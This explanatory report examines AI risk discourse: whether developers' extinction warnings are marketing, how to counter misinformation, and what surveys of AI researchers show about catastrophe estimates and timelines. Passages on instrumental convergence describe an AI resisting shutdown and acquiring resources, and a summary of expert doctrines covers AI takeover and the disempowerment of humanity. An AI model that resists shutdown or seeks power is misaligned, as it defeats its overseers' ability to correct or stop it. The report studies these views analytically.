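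Investors' reactions show that the sales pitch could work. For *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, Peck (2026) interviewed analysts and investors just after Coxon's posts. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence saw existential risk as good for the companies, because businesses and governments would have to buy AI to defend themselves against AI. An analyst at S&P said the end of civilization didn't really come up in meetings. But some investors feared that the talk would lead the White House to take a stake in the companies, and according to Big Technology, the risk of pauses and hearings makes the warnings terrible marketing. Both views of the warnings could be right, since the publicity is immediate and any regulation would come later.

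Even if the warnings help sales, the companies may not have made them for that reason. Scott Alexander, who ran the 2016 experiment with five essays, argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026) that they didn't. Amodei was debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was already worried that companies would neglect safety in a race. Many academics with nothing to sell are worried too, while Yann LeCun, who runs a $3 billion AI company, is not. This is strong evidence that Amodei, at least, is sincere. It is weaker evidence on whether the companies consider their business when choosing when and how to warn, since a sincere warning can also help the business.

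The election spending also suggests that AI companies aren't working together to obtain strict regulation. Anthropic funds a group that wants tighter rules, while OpenAI's president funds one that opposes such rules at the state level. A single national law might still suit large companies better than small ones, so either side could be acting out of self-interest.

Companies can exaggerate their AI's abilities as well as its dangers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, and in October it released hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts. Klainerman asks whether the releases were meant to justify the company's valuation or its claim to be approaching superintelligence, and says we don't know. But he accepts that many of the results are correct. The public would be misinformed if it dismissed a correct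 proof as hype, even if the company published it for publicity.

Campaigners and whistleblowers have incentives of their own. Big Technology mentions podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with lobby groups. But among the best-known whistleblowers, Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares, and Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a promise not to criticize the company. Campaign groups need donations, and they have sometimes overstated their case. Max Tegmark's 95% figure for opposition to a race exaggerates public support, and ControlAI's 10% chance of winning a ban exaggerates the campaign's prospects, but neither figure exaggerates the danger.

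A fairer complaint is that many warnings sound more certain than the evidence allows. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers and finds many bold claims with little support, including speculative calculations of when catastrophe would arrive. It also claims that alarm attracts political power and venture capital, but a review of papers can't show this. Big Technology calls the percentages that employees quote guesswork presented as mathematics. That seems right, but the criticism applies equally to anyone who is sure the risk is tiny.

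### How to prevent false claims from spreading

Baum's proposals for dealing with misinformation all face the same difficulty, because his definition includes claims that people present as true and that later turn out to be false. If two experts disagree about whether safety tests would expose a deceptive AI, then for any given system one of them must be wrong and is therefore spreading misinformation, but nobody yet knows which. Standard remedies are fine for clear falsehoods, such as Steven Pinker's 2018 claim that there were no projects to build AGI. Applying them to open questions could silence the side that turns out to be right.

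The mildest remedy is to educate people whom the public already listens to. Baum takes as his example programs that taught climate science to television weather forecasters. The forecasters were more skeptical about global warming than most earth scientists, but they were many viewers' main source on the environment. The equivalent for superintelligence would be to educate computer scientists who work on narrower kinds of AI but whom journalists ask about superintelligence. Baum doesn't report whether the forecasters' audiences learned anything. Prominent people are also busy, and some have already made up their minds. The main risk is that the educators pass on their own side of an open question, and the public then hears it from someone it trusts.

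If prominent people can't be persuaded, critics can try to deter them from making false claims by publicizing their errors. There is good evidence that the threat of this works with politicians. Nyhan and Reifler sent letters to a random group of American state legislators, warning that a fact-checker could damage their reputation and their chances of re-election. Those legislators made significantly fewer false statements than the others. But the fact-checker could look up the answers, which is often impossible for claims about superintelligence. Public criticism can also alienate the developers whom safety advocates need to influence, and professional contrarians may enjoy it.

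Employees can pressure companies from inside. Baum's precedent is the Google staff's successful opposition to Project Maven, which concerned a military contract rather than a false statement. The warnings of September 2026 are a closer match, because Coxon directly challenged how his former employers presented the danger, and colleagues supported him. Employees know things that outsiders don't, but journalists can rarely check their accounts of private conversations, and employees also have careers and opinions to defend.

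Journalists like to present two sides, so one approach is to offer them better debates, such as how far governments should regulate AI or what values a superintelligence should have. On climate, a debate about nuclear power or carbon taxes gives reporters a conflict to cover without reopening the question of whether the planet is warming. Baum cites no test of this idea. It also works less well for AI, because people debating what values to give a superintelligence can easily take for granted that someone will build one. Steering reporters away from the question of whether superintelligence is possible or dangerous would also hide a real disagreement.

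Legal duties are the slowest option. In *United States v. Philip Morris*, American courts found that nine tobacco companies and two trade associations had conspired to deceive the public about cancer. The deception had gone on for decades when the case began in 1999. The trial court ruled in 2006, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in 2009. AI could change radically in that time. A court would also need to establish what was true, and a law that let it rule on forecasts could punish honest mistakes.

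### Warnings in advance and corrections afterwards

Before people encounter a false claim, they can also learn why it is wrong and why others spread it. Psychologists call this inoculation. A 2024 review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, finds it promising, partly because corrections often work less well than hoped. Another reason to inoculate is that fact-checks tend to spread more slowly on social media than the falsehoods they address, as *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* notes. The evidence comes from subjects such as health, where it is usually clear which claim is false.

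The main risk is that telling people about motives gives them a reason to dismiss a claim without listening to the argument. They can dismiss an extinction warning if they have already heard that all such warnings are sales pitches, or a skeptic if they have heard that all skeptics work for the industry. Coxon tried to preempt this suspicion when he wrote "This is not a marketing stunt". Politico's respondents leaned towards believing employees like him, but nothing shows that his denial was the reason.

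To correct falsehoods that have already spread, Baum favored explaining in detail what is wrong, what is right and why. In a combined analysis of science education studies, this was the most effective way to change students' mistaken beliefs. He also advised against simply saying "X is false", because some research suggested that repeating a falsehood could strengthen belief in it.

That second piece of advice is out of date. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* describes three experiments with 1,718 people that looked for this backfire effect where it seemed most likely, with false claims people had never heard before, and found substantial evidence against it. Another team, in *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, failed to reproduce an earlier backfire result with vaccine myths. Connor Desai and Reimers cite research suggesting that corrections that repeat the falsehood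 may even work better than those that avoid it. In *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) conclude that the layout of a correction doesn't matter very much. People correcting a clear falsehood about AI can therefore worry less about accidentally spreading it.

Long explanations need an attentive audience, so they suit classrooms and experts better than short television interviews. Long videos and articles can reach some of the public, but probably only people who were already interested. A writer can refute the claim that nobody is trying to build superintelligence by listing the companies that are. No similar list can refute the claim that superintelligence would be safe, or that it would kill everyone.

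## How much do AI researchers agree about superintelligence and its dangers?

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance that AI would wipe out humanity. The figure came from an AI Impacts survey that is still the natural reference point for researchers' views, but it was only one of several numbers the respondents gave.

### The AI Impacts survey of 2023

AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. It found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses in October 2023, a response rate of 15% (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). It had first offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, and offered $50 to everyone else after the paid group responded at a much higher rate.

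Each respondent saw a random selection of the questions. Nearly all respondents estimated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which does every task better than human workers, will exist at some point. Nearly all also answered one of three questions about extinction. The last column below comes from the journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

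| What respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as human extinction, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |
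| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |

These answers are not fully consistent. Extinction from AI advances includes extinction from losing control of AI, so the second can't be more likely than the first. Yet the people whose question mentioned loss of control gave higher estimates. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The wording probably affected the answers, which is called a framing effect. Naming a cause may make extinction easier to imagine.

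The means are roughly two to three times the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) were more likely than bad ones, almost half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

AI Impacts came closest to asking about superintelligence when it asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) there would be AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median respondent gave this a 10% chance within two years of HLMI and a 60% chance within thirty. Respondents also rated the argument that AI doing its own research would cause an intelligence explosion, and the median answer was that it had about an even chance of being broadly correct.

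Most respondents (70%) wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. They agreed more about this than about what would happen, and much more than about how fast AI should progress. When asked which rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress.

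### 2047 or 2116?

AI Impacts combined all the answers into a forecast that gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047. It asked a separate group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which it calls full automation of labor. That forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116. The dates are 69 years apart, even though the two events seem almost identical, since an occupation is made up of tasks.

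Grace and colleagues don't know why the two forecasts differ. The respondents who forecast full automation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest cases could easily have led them to give later dates. Only the respondents who forecast high-level machine intelligence were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

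A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Some respondents named the year by which HLMI would have a 50% chance of being feasible, and others gave its probability by certain years. The first wording produced a date 17 years away and the second a date 34 years away.

The date someone quotes therefore depends on which question wording they choose. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found that the earlier date, for HLMI, had been reported far more widely than the later one, for full automation. He combined both sets of answers, used medians instead of means, and got 2073. He also found that a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, while another quarter gave more than 60%.

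Many respondents may not have realized how much they disagreed. When AI Impacts asked how much their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Opinions were so widely spread that some of the 44% probably overestimated how typical their views were.

### The 2024 results

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report, says that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people and received 2,052 answers, a response rate of 10%. AI Impacts analyzed 1,580 of the answers after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

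The median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but the mean rose only from 16% to 18%. The median exaggerates the change because people tend to give round numbers. Few answer between 5% and 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of respondents say 10% or more. Across all three versions of the question, the share who said 10% or more rose from about 47% to 51%. Even this small rise may not be a real change of opinion, because the 2024 survey had a lower response rate and a somewhat different group of respondents.

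The expected dates also moved earlier, from 2047 to 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and from 2116 to 2098 for full automation. That still leaves 56 years between the two.

Portfolio also mentions that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies publish less and less in the venues from which AI Impacts takes its names. AI Impacts is therefore least likely to invite the people who know most about the newest systems.

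### What critics say about the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many of them were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich also doubted that most respondents had analyzed the risks carefully.

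The assumption about HLMI can't explain the survey's main result. Only the first question in the table above includes that assumption. Respondents gave higher estimates on the three questions directly about extinction, which don't include it.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complained that the questions never said how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, noted that the six venues include no AI ethics conference. This is a fair complaint, because people at those conferences might have quite different priorities. She also suspected that senior people ignore such invitations while junior ones answer, but seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates of how likely an extremely bad outcome is.

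Other critics point out that AI Impacts has received some of its funding from organizations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and regards AI as a major threat. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in *FAQ* (2025) that much of the money raised for the survey goes to paying respondents, which is meant to reduce bias, and that funding for this kind of work is easy to find without trying to please anyone.

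### Would the people who didn't answer have said the same?

The most serious worry is non-response bias, because 85% of the people AI Impacts reached did not answer. On the general question, 47% of respondents gave extinction or a similar outcome a chance of 10% or more. If everyone who ignored the survey would have given a lower estimate, the share among all the researchers contacted would be:

15% × 47% ≈ 7%

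If all the nonrespondents would have said 10% or more, the share would be 7% + 85% = 92%. Unless we have some reason to think that respondents resemble nonrespondents, we can learn very little from the survey about the field as a whole.

Grace gives several reasons to think that worried researchers weren't especially likely to take part. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so it gave them no special reason to accept. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, which suggests that the questions about extinction didn't make many people quit. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, so the AI safety community can't have made up much of the sample.

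Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given the subject little or no thought. These people are unlikely to have answered because they were worried about extinction.

This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but it makes the survey weaker evidence of what researchers think after careful consideration. Someone who has discussed smarter-than-human machines only a few times has not weighed the evidence about them, so even if every respondent had answered 5% on that basis, their agreement would not be an expert consensus.

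Some bias could also lead surveys to understate concern. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract people who are optimistic about the field's potential. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave higher estimates of extinction risk but were less likely than average to respond.

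Grace accepts that the forecasts are unreliable and that non-response bias is hard to eliminate. She also concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% is for literal extinction, because the questions combine it with permanent disempowerment. Her main claim is more modest than a forecast. People used to say that nobody who works in AI was worried about existential risk, and thousands of survey answers show that this is false. The objections don't undermine that claim, but they are a problem for headlines that treat 5% as a measurement of the danger.

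### The UCL survey

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London (UCL) argue against asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and hides how varied and uncertain their views are. The team instead asked researchers about their attitudes and let them describe their worries in their own words.

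The team collected the names of 165,226 people who had posted AI papers online between January 2020 and February 2024. It invited 99,516 of them, chosen at random, and collected answers in June and July 2024. It offered no payment. The paper reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey:

| | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Started | 7,595 | 7.6% |
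| Completed | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Analyzed | 4,260 | 4.3% |

Grace contrasts a 4% response rate for UCL with 15% for AI Impacts. This is a little unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question. A better comparison counts only people who reached the end, which gives 14% of those contacted by AI Impacts and 5.3% of those invited by UCL. AI Impacts still had a much higher response rate, and it made more effort to measure non-response bias.

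UCL's larger sample is also broader, including scientists who apply AI in other fields and social scientists who study it. It therefore better reflects the views of people who work with AI in general, but is probably less representative of those who might build superintelligence.

Of these respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in a 2023 survey. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. UCL did not define AGI, so respondents may have had very different systems in mind.

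UCL emphasizes that only 3% of respondents named existential risk when asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?". The most common answers were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%).

The 3% for existential risk depends on how the team sorted the answers. People worried about superintelligence could also have been counted under alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) or disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these to existential risk gives at most 12%, and possibly less because one answer could fall into up to three categories. That would still be a minority, but the largest single category, malicious use, got only 11%.

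### How 5% and 3% can both be true

The UCL and AI Impacts surveys used different questions, so the UCL result does not refute the AI Impacts result. Suppose 100 researchers take both surveys. Asked for the probability of extinction or something similar, 30 of them say 1%, 25 say 5%, 30 say 10% and 15 say 50%. The median answer is 5%, and 45% of the researchers say 10% or more, which is within the range that AI Impacts found.

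The same 100 people then name their single greatest worry. Three of those who said 50% name extinction. The other 97 name harms such as misuse, misinformation and unemployment, which they consider much more likely or much closer. Existential risk is therefore the greatest worry of 3%, though nobody has changed their mind between the two surveys.

In the AI Impacts survey, which also produced the median of 5%, respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern according to 86% of them, while a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly chosen goals ranked seventh for extreme concern.

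A 5% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today amounts to 400 million deaths on average, so it is still odd that anyone who believes in that chance would worry more about privacy. Some respondents may have been thinking of disempowerment instead of death, or of a date after their lifetimes. Others may have taken "worries" to mean problems they deal with at work. But some probably gave their 5% without much thought, as some members of the public may do in polls. The UCL result does not contradict the median from AI Impacts, but it is a reason to suspect that many researchers are not firmly committed to their estimates.

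It also doesn't support O'Donovan and colleagues' conclusion that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence, because a person can expect superintelligence and still worry most about who will misuse it.

### A panel that answers every month

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, takes a third approach by selecting a panel of prominent people and questioning them repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists and technologists, with members of the public for comparison. The institute also includes superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term predictions.

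The panel is not a random sample of AI researchers. In 2025, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, so fewer than half came from computer science or the industry. Only 20 worked for one of five leading AI companies. But the same people answer repeatedly, so a change in the results is more likely to reflect a change of mind. The experts also explain their reasoning, and the institute can later check who was right.

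To make such checks possible, the institute defines its terms much more precisely than AI Impacts or UCL do. For a survey in April and May 2026, it defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. The system also had to cost no more than five times as much to run as human labor. Panelists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

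In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that it will happen. If it does, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that panelists never reach agreement this century. With that chance included, the overall probability reaches 50% when the probability conditional on agreement is 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%). That is halfway between the probabilities forecast for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

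Asking panelists to predict one another's opinions can also cause confusion. In 2025 the average expert expected 23% of the panel to say that the world in 2030 most closely matched a scenario of rapid AI progress. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its report.

In May and June 2026, the institute asked about catastrophes. It defined one as an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's forecasts for a catastrophe of this kind caused by AI:

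| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. An expert's overall estimate would depend on how likely they think each scenario is, so quoting the 2% or the 10% without its scenario would be misleading.

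These figures also aren't directly comparable with those of AI Impacts, because they cover different outcomes. A pandemic that AI helped to cause could kill a billion people but leave humanity in charge of its future, which would count for the institute but not for AI Impacts. A peaceful but permanent takeover by machines would count only for AI Impacts. Even so, both groups of experts gave extremely severe outcomes a chance of several percent or more, at least if AI progresses quickly.

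The experts were more pessimistic than the public about smaller disasters. They gave a 62% chance that an event caused by AI would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the public gave 35%.

### Other surveys and their limits

Several other surveys cover parts of the same ground, though most say little about superintelligence. O’Donovan and colleagues summarize three of them.

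In a survey of 475 AAAI members, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Someone could agree and still expect a new method to succeed within ten years, so the result doesn't necessarily show skepticism about AGI, though it is sometimes read that way. The sample is small, and what counts as "current approaches" will change every year.

Bao and colleagues surveyed 2,352 AI scientists, with a response rate of about 8%, and grouped them by how they saw AI's risks and benefits. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21% of the public. The risks were AI's effects on society in general. Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts and found them more optimistic than the public, though both groups wanted more regulation. We can't infer the experts' views on extinction from their support for regulation,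 since people can want regulation for many other reasons.

Earlier surveys of researchers also gave mixed results. Grace and colleagues cite a 2019 survey, completed by 524 of the 2,652 people invited, in which the median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome from high-level machine intelligence was 2%. In a 2022 survey of researchers in computational linguistics, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. However, 327 of the 6,323 people in the target group took part, and they could have read "plausibly" as anything from barely possible to quite likely.

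How a survey defines catastrophe can greatly affect its results. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. That finding is far more alarming than those of the other surveys, but IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) explains that a catastrophe could be a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilization-scale damage to democracy or privacy. An expensive cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The experts also included policy advisers and governance specialists, so the results don't reflect the views of AI researchers alone.

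People who work on existential risk give the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leaders in AI safety and related fields, gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. They have probably thought about the subject more than almost anyone, but many chose their careers because they were already worried, so their estimates don't represent the views of AI researchers in general.

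Palisade Research, a non-profit founded by Jeffrey Ladish, published conversations with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It found them through personal contacts and says they are not representative. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at two of these companies, put the chance of extinction at about 50%, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. A random sample of staff at the leading companies would be much more informative, but none of these surveys has one.

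Only one of the surveys took place after the warnings of September 2026. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 authors of AI papers online from October 1 to 9. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, with AGI defined as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Another 24% expected it within two years. Only 6% thought superintelligence existed. 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system could pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33% found it somewhat plausible.

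Nearly 40% of the Cybernews respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced AI. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same survey, reports that more than half favored slowing or stopping it, which would mean that more than a tenth wanted to stop it. In 2023, 35% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred slower progress. The apparent increase is large, but the evidence for it is weak because the questions were different and a random sample of 103 people would have a margin of error of about 10 points. The answers could still be an early sign that researchers became more cautious during 2026, and a larger survey with the 2023 wording would show whether they did.

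### Where researchers agree

In the table below, "most agree" means at least two-thirds of respondents, which is a lower standard than expert consensus. The Future of Life Institute calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists broadly agree that superintelligence will be safe and controllable. The claim that matters most to this proposal is that someone could establish this, and it is marked "not asked" because none of these surveys reports a question about it.

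| Claim | Researchers' position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety research should have a higher priority | Most agree | 70% (AI Impacts, 2023) |
| AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks | Most agree | 87% (UCL, 2024) |
| HLMI is more likely to have good outcomes than bad ones | Most agree, narrowly | 68% (AI Impacts, 2023) |
| Scaling up current approaches is unlikely to produce AGI | Most agreed, but the answers may be out of date | 76% of 475 AAAI members |
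| AI has at least a 10% chance of causing extinction or similar disempowerment | Split | 41% to 51%, depending on wording (AI Impacts, 2023); 51% (AI Impacts, 2024) |
| AGI is inevitable | Split | 51% agree, 24% disagree (UCL, 2024) |
| Machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048 | Split | The middle half of estimates runs from 1% to 60% (Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 data) |
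| Slower AI progress would be better for humanity | Split | 35% prefer slower, 38% faster (AI Impacts, 2023) |
| Developers could show that a superintelligence is safe before they build it | Not asked | None |
| Governments should forbid superintelligence until then | Not asked | Cybernews asked only about slowing or stopping advanced AI |
| Literal extinction is more likely than permanent disempowerment | Not asked | AI Impacts combined the two |

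## Why do AI researchers disagree, and does structured argument bring them closer?

Experts' forecasts about AI vary because each expert is unsure and because experts disagree with one another. For example, if one expert thinks AI is equally likely to assist with 10% or 20% of work hours in 2030, and another thinks 20% and 30% are equally likely, each expert's uncertainty has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 25. Their average forecasts, 15% and 25%, also have a variance of 25, so the total is 50, half from uncertainty and half from disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found a similar split, with 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts coming from uncertainty within each expert and 51% from disagreement between them. Even if argument brought every expert to the same central forecast, about half of the variation would remain.

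Researchers' opinions on catastrophe differ far more than those forecasts of AI's abilities and use. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun considers it effectively zero. Researchers might disagree this much because they define the outcome differently, expect AI to progress at different speeds, don't know each other's arguments, start from different assumptions, or have jobs and reputations to protect.

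### Do skeptics know the arguments?

Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. The response rate was roughly 10%. Of the respondents, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have held both views.

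About 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence, a basic concept in AI safety, or had heard only the name. It is the idea that intelligent systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals. An AI whose goal is to cure a disease and one whose goal is to win at chess would both fail if switched off, and both would do better with more computing power. Each therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown and acquire resources, even if it has no wish to live. Field writes in the summary that only 21% had heard of the concept, but the detailed results show that 21% knew it well or fairly well.

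People who knew the concept were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Of those who knew the concept at least fairly well, 29% thought future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, but a survey that measures both at the same time can't show which causes which. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but people who already worry also have more reason to read about AI safety and come across the term. Something else may also cause both. For example, a person who joins a safety fellowship learns its vocabulary and spends time with worried colleagues. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge fellowship that supported the study.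 The sample included only about ten safety researchers, but if they knew all the terms and were very worried, they could produce much of a weak correlation.

Knowing a term is also a poor measure of knowing the idea. Fifty-one percent of respondents agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs, so at least 14% must have accepted something close to instrumental convergence without really knowing the term.

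A better test is to teach people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field gave each respondent one of four short texts at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Field takes this as a sign that researchers hold firm worldviews. That may be true, but only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The reading also took less than five minutes, which makes it a weak test of whether teaching works.

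In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed about 100 AI researchers, presented them with standard arguments for existential risk and asked what they thought. Field reports that they preferred technical material by other machine-learning researchers to more philosophical writing, but this doesn't show that the technical material persuaded them. The limited evidence on talks is no more encouraging, since none of the ten self-described experts at the Harvard event on extinction raised their estimate.

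### Three views of the future

Researchers can know the same arguments and still disagree about the assumptions behind them. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' public statements into three groups.

| Doctrine | How capable will AI become? | Can people control it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Superintelligence is possible and may come within years | Yes, its operators can | Whoever builds it first can overpower everyone else |
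| Extinction | Superintelligence is possible and may come soon | No, unless someone first solves the problem of giving it the right goals | Humanity dies out or permanently loses power |
| Replacement | AI takes over much human work, but progress is slower and more limited | AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten humanity's survival | States and economies continue in recognizable form |

Supporters of the dominance and extinction doctrines agree about how powerful AI will become and expect it to speed up its own development, but they disagree about whether people can control it. Rapid progress is therefore evidence against the replacement doctrine but does little to settle the disagreement between the other two.

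The categories are useful, though they leave some positions out. Someone might expect several countries to build superintelligence at about the same time, so that none can dominate, or might expect a controllable superintelligence whose owners share its benefits. Amadori and colleagues acknowledge that many experts hedge between doctrines. They don't count how many experts hold each view, so the paper doesn't show which is most common. All four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, or at Conjecture, an AI company.

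### What skeptics say

Field asked respondents what was wrong with the case for catastrophe. One wrote, "The current approach does not lead to general AI at all!" At the time, only 27% thought existing methods could produce AGI, which Field defined as AI better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. The mathematical results of 2026 have weakened this objection considerably, although mathematics is only one part of research.

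Another respondent argued that language models "have no intrinsic motivations or objectives". This is a good reply to the fear that AI will hate people, but a weaker one to the instrumental convergence argument, because a system pursuing a goal that a user gave it can still have a reason to resist shutdown.

A third complained that people who predict superintelligence "extrapolate naively from a graph/set of datapoints". Trends do stop, and nobody can prove that this one won't, but the skeptic also needs a reason to expect it to stop before AI becomes dangerous. Simple extrapolation also has a better record than this complaint suggests, as the results of a forecasting tournament, discussed below, show.

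The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman accepts that some AI systems improve parts of themselves. AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, and AlphaEvolve has improved algorithms used to train the language model it runs on. But in each case, people designed the framework and chose the objective. Klainerman compares this to the effort to create life from chemicals, in which chemists have made many of the components but are still far from getting them to sustain one another. He also doubts that an optimization process could invent a new scientific framework, because there is no obvious score for it to maximize in moving from, say, Newtonian mechanics to general relativity.

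This is a serious objection to the claim that an intelligence explosion is certain, but a less convincing reason to expect safety. The comparison with biology shows that a self-sustaining process can be much harder to achieve than its parts, but it doesn't show that AI will fail to achieve one. An AI might also be dangerous without making a discovery like relativity, if it were far better than people at engineering, hacking and persuasion, all of which have measurable results.

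Some skeptics agree that AI is dangerous and object only to the emphasis on extinction. One of Field's respondents thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another worried about harms that build up slowly, such as inequality and fake news. These people's views may be closer to those of the worried researchers than their answers to a question about extinction suggest.

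### Jobs, funding and reputation

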